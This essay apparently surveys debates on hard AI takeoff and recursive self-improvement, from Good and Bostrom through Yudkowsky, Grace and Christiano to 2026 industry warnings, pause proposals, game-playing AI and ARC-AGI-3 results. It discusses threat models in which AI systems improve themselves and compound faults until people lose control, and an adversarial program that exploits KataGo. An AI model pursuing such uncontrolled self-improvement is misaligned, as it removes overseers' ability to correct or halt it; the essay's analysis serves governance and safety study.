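# Warning signs of a hard takeoff: which AI milestones would show that recursive self-improvement is near

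## What is a hard takeoff, and what would count as a warning sign?

A hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff or "FOOM", is a rise from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to AI far beyond human ability within months or less, too fast for governments and other institutions to respond while it happens. A soft or slow takeoff is the same rise spread over years, with large, visible economic effects well before the end. No hard takeoff has occurred. In the usual account of how one might, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and each improved system is better at that work than the last. Belief in a hard takeoff is widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, the blogger Noah Smith wrote in his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptical guest essay by the futurist Ramez Naam.

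### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*).

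A machine that produced a slightly better successor every ten years would satisfy every step of Good's argument, so the argument doesn't establish how fast improvement would be. It also starts from a machine that beats people at everything, but AI has taken on the work of AI development piece by piece, and no single day marks when Good's premise becomes true. Good also expected that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. A reader in 1965 who accepted this would have watched brain research for warning signs. Any choice of warning signs depends on a theory of how such a machine will be developed, and that theory may be wrong.

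### Bostrom's takeoff speeds

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. He measured from the point when a machine matches an ordinary adult to the point when it reaches what he called strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

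Bostrom based these categories on what people could still do. Over decades, they could train experts, negotiate treaties and try one approach after another. Over months or a few years, they could respond in some ways but would hardly have time to build new institutions. In a takeoff lasting hours, they might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to change the outcome, which would depend entirely on preparations already in place. The terms have since changed meaning. A six-month rise is moderate by Bostrom's definition but is now commonly called a hard takeoff, because few legislatures could act within it. A five-year rise, also moderate by Bostrom's definition, is now called soft.

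Bostrom used "crossover" for the point partway through a takeoff after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from the people working on it. He expected growth to speed up from there because the effort going into improvement would increase with the system's ability. The reading-group guide considers this argument weak because projects often attract more effort without growing large enough to supply most of their own inputs.

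An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is related to a hard takeoff but distinct from it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. This could produce a hard takeoff, but it could also begin while AI was still below human level at many things and fade before AI far surpassed human level.

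### Degrees of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the term. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

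Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a Chinese survey, counts a change as recursive self-improvement only if it lasts and the changed system takes part in the next round of improvement. This excludes many of the improvements AI makes. An AI that tunes somebody else's algorithm doesn't qualify. Neither does a model that reaches a better answer by spending longer on a question, because the user's next question goes to the same model.

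A real feedback loop can still be too weak to matter. The reading-group guide gives the example of Google making search 10% faster. If Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. Similarly, better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work on the next generation the current one could do. That share can range from none of the work to all of it, and it helps to separate three degrees.

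At the lowest level, AI assists researchers. Anthropic says that between 2023 and 2025, its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the results into their own files. People did the rest of the work, and would have done the same work more slowly without the chatbots.

Further along, AI does most of the work under human direction. Anthropic compares its models' progress to an employee's career. A newcomer gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. Only the most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Anthropic thinks Claude can do the first two kinds of work but is still much worse than skilled people at choosing problems. In one of the company's experiments, a team of AI agents designed every test in a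 safety research project, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would choose the research questions, run the experiments and train its successor, which would then repeat the process. People would mostly oversee and check the work. The pace would depend on how much computing power was available and how quickly the systems found better ways to use it.

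The step from directed work to the closed loop matters more than you would expect from the percentages. As long as people are needed for some part of the process, that part limits the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck when Claude began producing code faster than engineers could review it. A company could therefore automate nine tenths of its research and still speed up only modestly.

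In December 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Huxiu put its share of Google's production code at more than three quarters. At OpenAI, AI systems also ran much of the training of experimental models, according to Scribner. People still directed the research at these companies.

### Software and hardware

AI can improve AI through software or hardware, at very different speeds. Chan and colleagues define software broadly, to cover algorithms, code, training data and how a research team organises its work. A typical gain would be a training method that reaches the same result with less computation. A company can use the improved system for further research almost immediately, so the next round of improvement can begin soon after the last.

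Hardware progress means better chips and more of them. AI can shorten the design stage, and OpenAI has said, according to Huxiu, that AI improved chip designs by up to about 14% in power, performance and area. But companies must then manufacture the chips, build data centers for them and connect those to the grid, which Chan and colleagues estimate takes years. A takeoff that had to wait for new factories could hardly finish within months, so most discussion of a hard takeoff concerns software.

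Software progress still has physical limits, though. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a large training run can last three months or more. People disagree about whether these limits would prevent a takeoff.

The distinction also affects what outsiders could notice. Chip plants and data centres are noticeable because they occupy land and draw electricity. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) recommends that governments track where developers use large amounts of computing power, so that they learn early who is likely to build highly capable systems. This tracking would locate the machines but would not reveal how well their software worked. A company that found a far better training method could use it on chips it already owned, and outsiders would see no change.

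### Milestones, indicators and thresholds

A milestone is a stated achievement that an AI system either has or has not reached, such as fully autonomous driving. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed this milestone as a "canary", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Under this proposal, people should start paying closer attention to the risks of general AI once cars drive themselves everywhere.

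An indicator is a quantity tracked over time, such as scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. Salvaggio, who reports the estimate, notes that Anthropic commissioned it.

A threshold is a level of capability or speed at which a company or government has said it will act. Anthropic sets one at the point where a model could take over the jobs of its entry-level researchers. In a February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that the evidence for this was thin. Most of the formal tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own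 staff.

A milestone provides one date and no information after that. A continuous measure, such as the rate of progress, can show acceleration, but someone has to choose the value that calls for action. Anthropic, for instance, measures its overall research speed-up against a doubling, and METR (2026) noted in July that the company placed itself "well short of" that mark. A threshold adds a commitment to a number or a capability, and it is only as reliable as the measurement behind it.

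### What a warning sign has to do

Four demands separate a warning sign from an impressive event.

A warning sign must appear before the takeoff, which rules out Bostrom's crossover because it falls inside the takeoff. Detecting that an explosion has begun may still be valuable, and Chan and colleagues list it as a separate task from judging how likely one is. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) offers a way to look further ahead. Experts identify the achievements that stand between present systems and transformative AI, then map which ones depend on which. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) calls a milestone that underpins several others a "canary". A canary ought to come early, since the later abilities require it. But the map is a theory, and an AI system may reach those abilities by a route the experts did not map.

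The sign must also leave enough lead time, the interval between the sign and the event, for people to respond. How much is enough depends on the response. A company can halt a batch of experiments quickly, but Chan and colleagues point out that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. Anthropic observes that the infrastructure and trust behind arms-control verification took decades to build. Cremer and Whittlestone want enough time for the public to have a say, because the effects of AI may become too large to govern after the fact. A government that already has an emergency plan and the necessary legal powers can act on a warning that would come too late for an unprepared one.

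A good warning sign rarely appears when no takeoff is near. The share of a company's code written by AI is a poor sign by this test, because it would rise on the way to a hard takeoff, but just as surely if AI became an excellent programming tool and research then levelled off. At an expert workshop in July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that some observers saw the growing use of AI in AI research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A better sign would have to track something that sceptics expect not to happen, such as AI choosing fruitful research directions without help.

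Finally, a warning sign must be visible to people outside the company. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so much of the relevant evidence exists only inside the companies. CSET found that the public learns about the automation of AI research almost entirely through patchy, voluntary disclosure. Even an invited examiner may be unable to share what it finds. Salvaggio reports that in METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

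These demands conflict. Anyone can check whether a car drives itself through a city, but such a car contributes nothing to AI research, and its success may be weak evidence of how fast later progress will be. The fraction of research that AI completes without help is much more directly related to the mechanism of a takeoff, but a company can keep that figure secret, and it may rise steeply only when little time remains. Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed so deeply about how AI research works that the organisers concluded that new data might not settle the argument, and that it could be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

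## Would a hard takeoff give any warning?

CSET's workshop left open whether anyone could detect an intelligence explosion in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would show artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near until an AGI was already running. AGI is AI that can do the full range of mental work people do. Many researchers at the time thought it was too distant for anyone to do useful safety work yet, and Yudkowsky pointed out that this view implied waiting for such an event before starting. In a hard takeoff, waiting that long would leave at most months for the work.

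### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's model of an alarm comes from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the same research, gives the reporting rate for these groups as 38%. If three students had each decided independently, with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so about 98% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the rate fell to 10%.

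Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate to act on signs of danger because they don't want to look frightened. Each person stays calm and watches the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm gets people to leave, even though it usually rings when there is no fire and is weaker evidence of one than smoke coming under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. The equivalent for AI would be an event that let people treat AGI as imminent without fear of ridicule.

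Latané and Darley leaned towards a slightly different explanation, that calm companions lead a person to conclude the smoke is harmless. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, points this out in *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to Yudkowsky. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of evacuation research, leaves both explanations open. Other people's passivity may lower the risk a person perceives or lead them to ignore their own judgement. Better evidence would help people who misjudge the danger from AI, but those who are too embarrassed to act on the evidence they have need permission to do so.

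The experiment may also exaggerate how passive people are when they feel threatened. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of other bystanders mattered less when people saw a situation as dangerous. That is only partly reassuring, since a rising benchmark score has no physical effects that would alert people to danger.

### Why the evidence would stay arguable

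Yudkowsky also argues from history that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away; they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky accepts that other people who said "fifty years" were right.

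Two hand-picked cases can't establish how often inventions surprise their inventors, and Yudkowsky doesn't count the inventions that experts saw coming. The cases do show that an expert's doubt is weak evidence that an invention is far off. A twenty-sided die illustrates why that might be so. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if AGI depends on an insight that arrives at random, even a perfect forecaster would see no change beforehand. But if AGI comes from many small improvements, the remaining work shrinks, and people can measure it.

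The only people who can see a hard takeoff coming may all work in one place. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima. Researchers elsewhere tend to judge how far off a takeoff is by how hard their own work feels. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor guide because tools improve so fast. By his estimate, a single computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. As tools improve, companies pay their researchers to attempt whatever is still difficult, so the work never feels easy.

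He also doubted that confident sceptics were working from any model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of eminent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers. The first was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The second was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50 to 60%. Soon afterwards a new method reached about 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but probably closer to it than the panellist had expected.

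Yudkowsky argues in the essay that milestones are little better as warnings. He predicts that the first impressive tasks AI masters will be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so people can explain away each success by saying the task was easier than they had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than they had assumed. Prominent researchers had written publicly that they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their work stopped feeling hard, or when an AI impressed them with its intelligence in conversation. Yudkowsky thought AGI would already exist by the time these conditions held.

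Yudkowsky's argument combines two theses. The evidence thesis is that nothing short of a working AGI will convince everyone that AGI is near. He expected earlier signs, but he also expected people to argue about them. The coordination thesis is that people will not act together on whatever evidence they get. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers learned that aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing now. Yudkowsky argued that a society that does nothing with thirty years' notice won't suddenly become competent when the notice shrinks to five. Either thesis could be true without the other. Governments could agree about the danger and still fail to cooperate, or they could act on evidence that many experts disputed.

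### Grace's reply: people build alarms

Grace accepts that fear of looking foolish makes people less cautious, but she denies that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among passive actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when someone in a vest told them to go. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to pay or finish their meals before leaving. This evidence is anecdotal, as Grace partly admits, so it shows that alarms can fail but not how often.

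Her alternative is that concern builds slowly. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Grace finds the same pattern in larger risks. A few scientists worried that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, others investigated, and in 1976 a report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported their concern. Several countries then restricted the chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes between organisms, also began with a few researchers and led to the Asilomar conference on safety rules, though other scientists objected throughout. Grace finds no single event in either case that settled the matter for everyone.

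These cases count against the coordination thesis as a general law, but they allowed time to respond. Ozone loss did not go from barely measurable to overwhelming within months. The slow build-up would have to be largely complete before a hard takeoff started, and Grace concedes that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

Her most useful observation is that fire alarms are social inventions. People decided in advance how much smoke should set one off and that everyone must then leave. Writing such a rule before any fire doesn't make a person look frightened, and neither does obeying it. On this view, AI has no alarm mainly because nobody has built one, and the thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves are attempts to do so. Such an alarm can work even while people disagree about whether AGI is near, provided they have agreed in advance what to do when it goes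 off.

### Christiano's reply: weak systems come first

Grace's reply is mostly about how people behave, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, challenged the idea that the evidence would stay thin. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is excellent at it. The mediocre system would already speed up research a little, and similar systems would already be transforming the economy, so the world would have warning from living with these earlier versions.

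Christiano turned this into a test by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the prediction. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The four years must end before the single year begins. Otherwise the test would be trivial, because a growing economy that doubles in one year also doubles over any four-year period containing that year. Christiano likewise expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, which means a period of about 9% annual growth before one of about 41%.

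The "slow" takeoff in this debate is still fast by ordinary standards. Christiano thought several years would probably pass between AI that could bring 50% annual growth and AI that could bring 100%. Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

When the two debated in late 2021, Yudkowsky predicted instead that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year, with no four-year doubling, until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He accepted that weaker systems precede stronger ones, but denied that they come early enough, or are useful enough, to matter. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

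Much of the dispute is about whether an AI slightly worse than a transformative one would be slightly less useful or nearly useless. The nuclear reactor example partly supports both sides. The reaction dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.99 further fissions, but grows if the average is 1.01. A physicist measuring that average would have seen it rise gradually towards 1, while the neighbours would have noticed nothing. A smooth rise can therefore give plenty of warning to people who measure the right quantity and none to people who watch only its effects.

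This is a problem for using world output as a warning sign. Businesses take years to adopt new tools, so if AI went from merely useful to far superhuman in two years, output would not have time to complete a four-year doubling. Christiano's test would then class the takeoff as fast, even if the technology had improved smoothly throughout. Nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are over, so anyone using the test as an alarm would have to react to the first year or two of extraordinary growth. In 2026, world output was growing at far below 19% a year. On Christiano's view, that suggests a takeoff was still some way off. Yudkowsky expected growth to look ordinary until the end, so on his view it isn't evidence either way.

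The two men struggled to find nearer-term events they disagreed about, though they did bet on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The warnings of 2026

By 2026, some of the people best placed to see a takeoff coming were publicly warning about it. In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On June 4, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much of its own work Anthropic had handed to Claude.

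Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they thought unlikely. AI might do most of the work while people chose its direction, which they thought was probably where Anthropic was heading. Or AI might take over the work completely, in which case small faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, and expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

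Anthropic's essay proposed building the means to check that rivals had paused, and noted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. It did not propose that anyone stop in June 2026, so Fortune (2026) overstated the proposal when it reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause.

Many readers doubted Anthropic's motive. Only days earlier, the company had confidentially filed to go public, after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the call was genuine and gave a slowdown "zero chance", partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a brake would work. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, thought the essay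 mixed some marketing with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

The paper that Chan and colleagues published in September is harder to dismiss as marketing, because its 22 authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, as well as Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The group judged the evidence for a possible intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, but still wanted preparations at the highest levels of government, warning that the chance to act might be gone once an explosion began. They argued that governments should find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and limit an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Their proposals include emergency plans, war games, and procedures for pausing particular research workloads in data centres.

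### Was that an alarm?

Clark's estimate was not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, though part of what Yudkowsky thought impossible had happened. He had predicted that no sign would lead people to agree that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a stated number of years, or to agree on what to do about it. Clark published an estimate of this kind for an event closely related to AGI, but other people did not adopt it, and there was no agreed response for it to trigger. The evidence thesis has held up in that respect, since the apparent signs of AGI were stronger than in 2017 and people still disagreed about whether they were signs at all.

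Yudkowsky also expected the state of knowledge to stay much as it was in 2017 until very near the end. This prediction has held up less well, because AI companies can now measure how much of their research AI performs, and they had no comparable measure in 2017. The prediction could still be right if the end is near, but nobody can check that in advance.

Embarrassment no longer looks like the main obstacle. Grace thought that a public statement from a figure such as Stephen Hawking would work more like an alarm than any technical feat, because it lets other people worry without having to trust their own judgement. The September paper did this many times over, yet no coordinated slowdown had followed by December 2026. Anthropic's stated reason for not pausing alone was that doing so would change who was in front and achieve little else. In the smoke experiment, a student who leaves the room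 is safer whatever the others do, but a company that stops while its rivals carry on loses its lead and may leave the world no safer, even if an alarm has made stopping acceptable.

The warnings led to promises of talks and more measurement, but not to a slowdown. Axios reported that Anthropic planned to discuss recursive self-improvement with lawmakers and to bring policymakers, researchers and rival companies together. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how AI was changing their research. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The call for an option to pause came between those two months. Mandatory reporting rules either did not properly cover AI used inside companies or did not specify what to report.

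Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, which is close to Grace's idea of an alarm that people build. The hard part is deciding what should set off the alarm. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but didn't specify any of the three itself.

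## What did victories at board and video games signal?

For decades, victories at games were the best-known candidates for a warning sign in AI. A game has fixed rules and a winner, so it is clear when a program has won. People have found it much harder to agree on what a win shows about AI in general.

### Chess: Deep Blue, 1997

In November 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. Their forecast was thirty years too early. In 1958, they and their colleague Cliff Shaw suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect.

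The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also linked chess to general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that beat everyone would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. If he had been right, a computer chess champion would have been proof that general AI had arrived.

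IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It used 480 custom chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. The program looked many moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand, and picked the move that led to the best score against the opponent's best replies. It could not play draughts or discuss poetry, and IBM retired it after the match. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told *The New York Times*.

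The inventor Ray Kurzweil came much closer to the date. In 1990, he extrapolated the steadily rising ratings of chess programs and expected a computer to become champion by 2000. His forecast didn't rely on a theory of what mental abilities chess requires, so it didn't indicate what the win would mean.

### Go: AlphaGo, 2016

Deep Blue's method did not work for Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for scoring positions. Soon after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer win at Go might take a hundred years or more. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take another ten years.

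AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion in October 2015. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Lee had expected to win by at least that margin.

DeepMind trained one neural network on about 30 million Go positions to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. The first network narrowed the search to a few promising moves, and the second replaced the hand-written formula that Deep Blue had used to evaluate positions. Go players were right that Deep Blue's kind of search would not be enough, but adding these two networks was sufficient, and they were far short of general intelligence.

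AlphaGo could only play Go, and programs of its type have strange weaknesses even at that game. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a similar system that is far stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by setting up a kind of encirclement that KataGo misjudged. Amateurs could learn the trick and win with it.

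### How AlphaZero improved itself

DeepMind then did without the human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules alone, and AlphaZero (2018) did the same for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero's training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. At first, its settings are random and both outputs are worthless.
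2. Before each move, a tree search runs about 800 simulations of how the game might continue. At each branch, it follows the move with the highest Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n). Q is the average value found so far through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N counts visits to the position, n counts visits to the move, and c is a constant.
3. The program chooses a move, favouring those the search visited most. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw.
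4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's visit counts and its value moves closer to the actual result. The next games use the adjusted network.

The formula in the second step balances moves that look good against moves that the search has barely examined. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits scores about 0.57. A move with an average value of 0.3, a probability of 0.2 and 4 visits scores 0.7, so the search tries the second move next.

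The program improves because a search gives better answers than the network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero's final network had a rating of about 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games for every one it loses. Training teaches the network to produce those better answers without a search, so the next search starts from a better guess.

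AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Each change in this loop lasted, and the changed system took part in the next round, so the loop meets both conditions in Huxiu's survey of recursive self-improvement. The rules of chess never change and fit into a short program, so AlphaZero could play 44 million training games without waiting for anything in the outside world. Every game also ended in a clear result, which helped make the improvement fast. But the same rules limit how much there is to learn, and a player close to perfection has little left to gain, which is partly why the improvement levelled off.

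The loop also changed only the network's internal settings. People wrote the search procedure and the learning rule, and chose the size of the network. To make AlphaGo Zero stronger, DeepMind's researchers doubled the network's depth and trained it for longer. A system that could make that kind of change to itself would be much closer to what Good imagined.

In October 2017, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate about takeoff, because a simple design had passed the range of human ability in three days without human games. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a leap at one narrow task shows little about whether a single system could leap ahead at most tasks at once. His objection fits what happened next, since AlphaZero needed a separate training run for each of its three games. But Yudkowsky was right that human ability is not a natural stopping point. A program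 that can generate its own practice and check its own results may spend very little time near human level.

### Poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so they have to bluff, and many people thought bluffing depended on reading opponents. In January 2017, Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Betting sites had reportedly offered odds of four to one against it.

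Libratus learned poker by playing simulated hands against itself. At each decision, it calculated how much better every other action would have done, then chose the better actions more often in later hands. In a two-player game, the average of these strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. Such a strategy includes bluffs because a player who bets only with good cards is easy to beat, so Libratus bluffed without reading its opponents. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after training that cost about $150 in computing. It played the same way against everyone and could not play any other game.

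StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games in which players act continuously, see only part of the map and make choices whose benefits come many minutes later. Experts thought that playing them well would require long-term planning, and researchers surveyed in 2016 typically predicted that AI would take several years to beat the best StarCraft players. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating recordings of human games. It then trained in a league of many versions of itself, because plain self-play can cycle through strategies when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Some versions were trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

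By October 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, though it had not beaten the world champion in a formal match. Its planning could still be poor. In an exhibition game that January, an earlier version kept marching its whole army back and forth in response to a professional who repeatedly flew a few units in and out of its base.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, after ten months of training that amounted to about 45,000 years of play. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the program could not play the others without more training. The learning algorithm was general enough that OpenAI also used it to teach a robot hand to turn a block, but that took a separate training run.

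### What carried over to language models

AlphaZero's most important influence came years later, in the training of language models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model on problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, the program marked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. The model's accuracy on a demanding high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

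DeepSeek tried AlphaZero's tree search and abandoned it. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, and the researchers could not train a network to judge half-finished solutions reliably. As in AlphaZero, the model still learned from its own attempts, graded by an exact check.

AlphaZero could start from random play because one side usually wins even a game between beginners. A language model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 attempts have about a 47% chance of including at least one success, but if each has a 0.01% chance, that falls to less than 1%. Language models learn enough from human writing to succeed occasionally on many problems.

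This kind of training works best where results can be checked easily and exactly, as with mathematical answers and code that must pass tests. Feedback is much scarcer where it takes months to tell whether a choice was good, as it often does when a researcher picks a problem.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

General-purpose language models can now play games that nobody trained them for. The main test of this is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Its games show a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and offer a few actions, with no stated rules or goal. A player has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning.

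The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how quickly a player learns. The score for each completed level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the AI's, with the result squared. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, and *Schema* (2026) gives a formula in which the sixth level has six times the weight of the first. A perfect score requires finishing every level about as efficiently as the baseline, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

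Language models played very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, the models correctly identified an action's local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole.

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, accepted such settings as fair if they were available to all customers and not developed for the test. ARC Prize now reports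 results both ways.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
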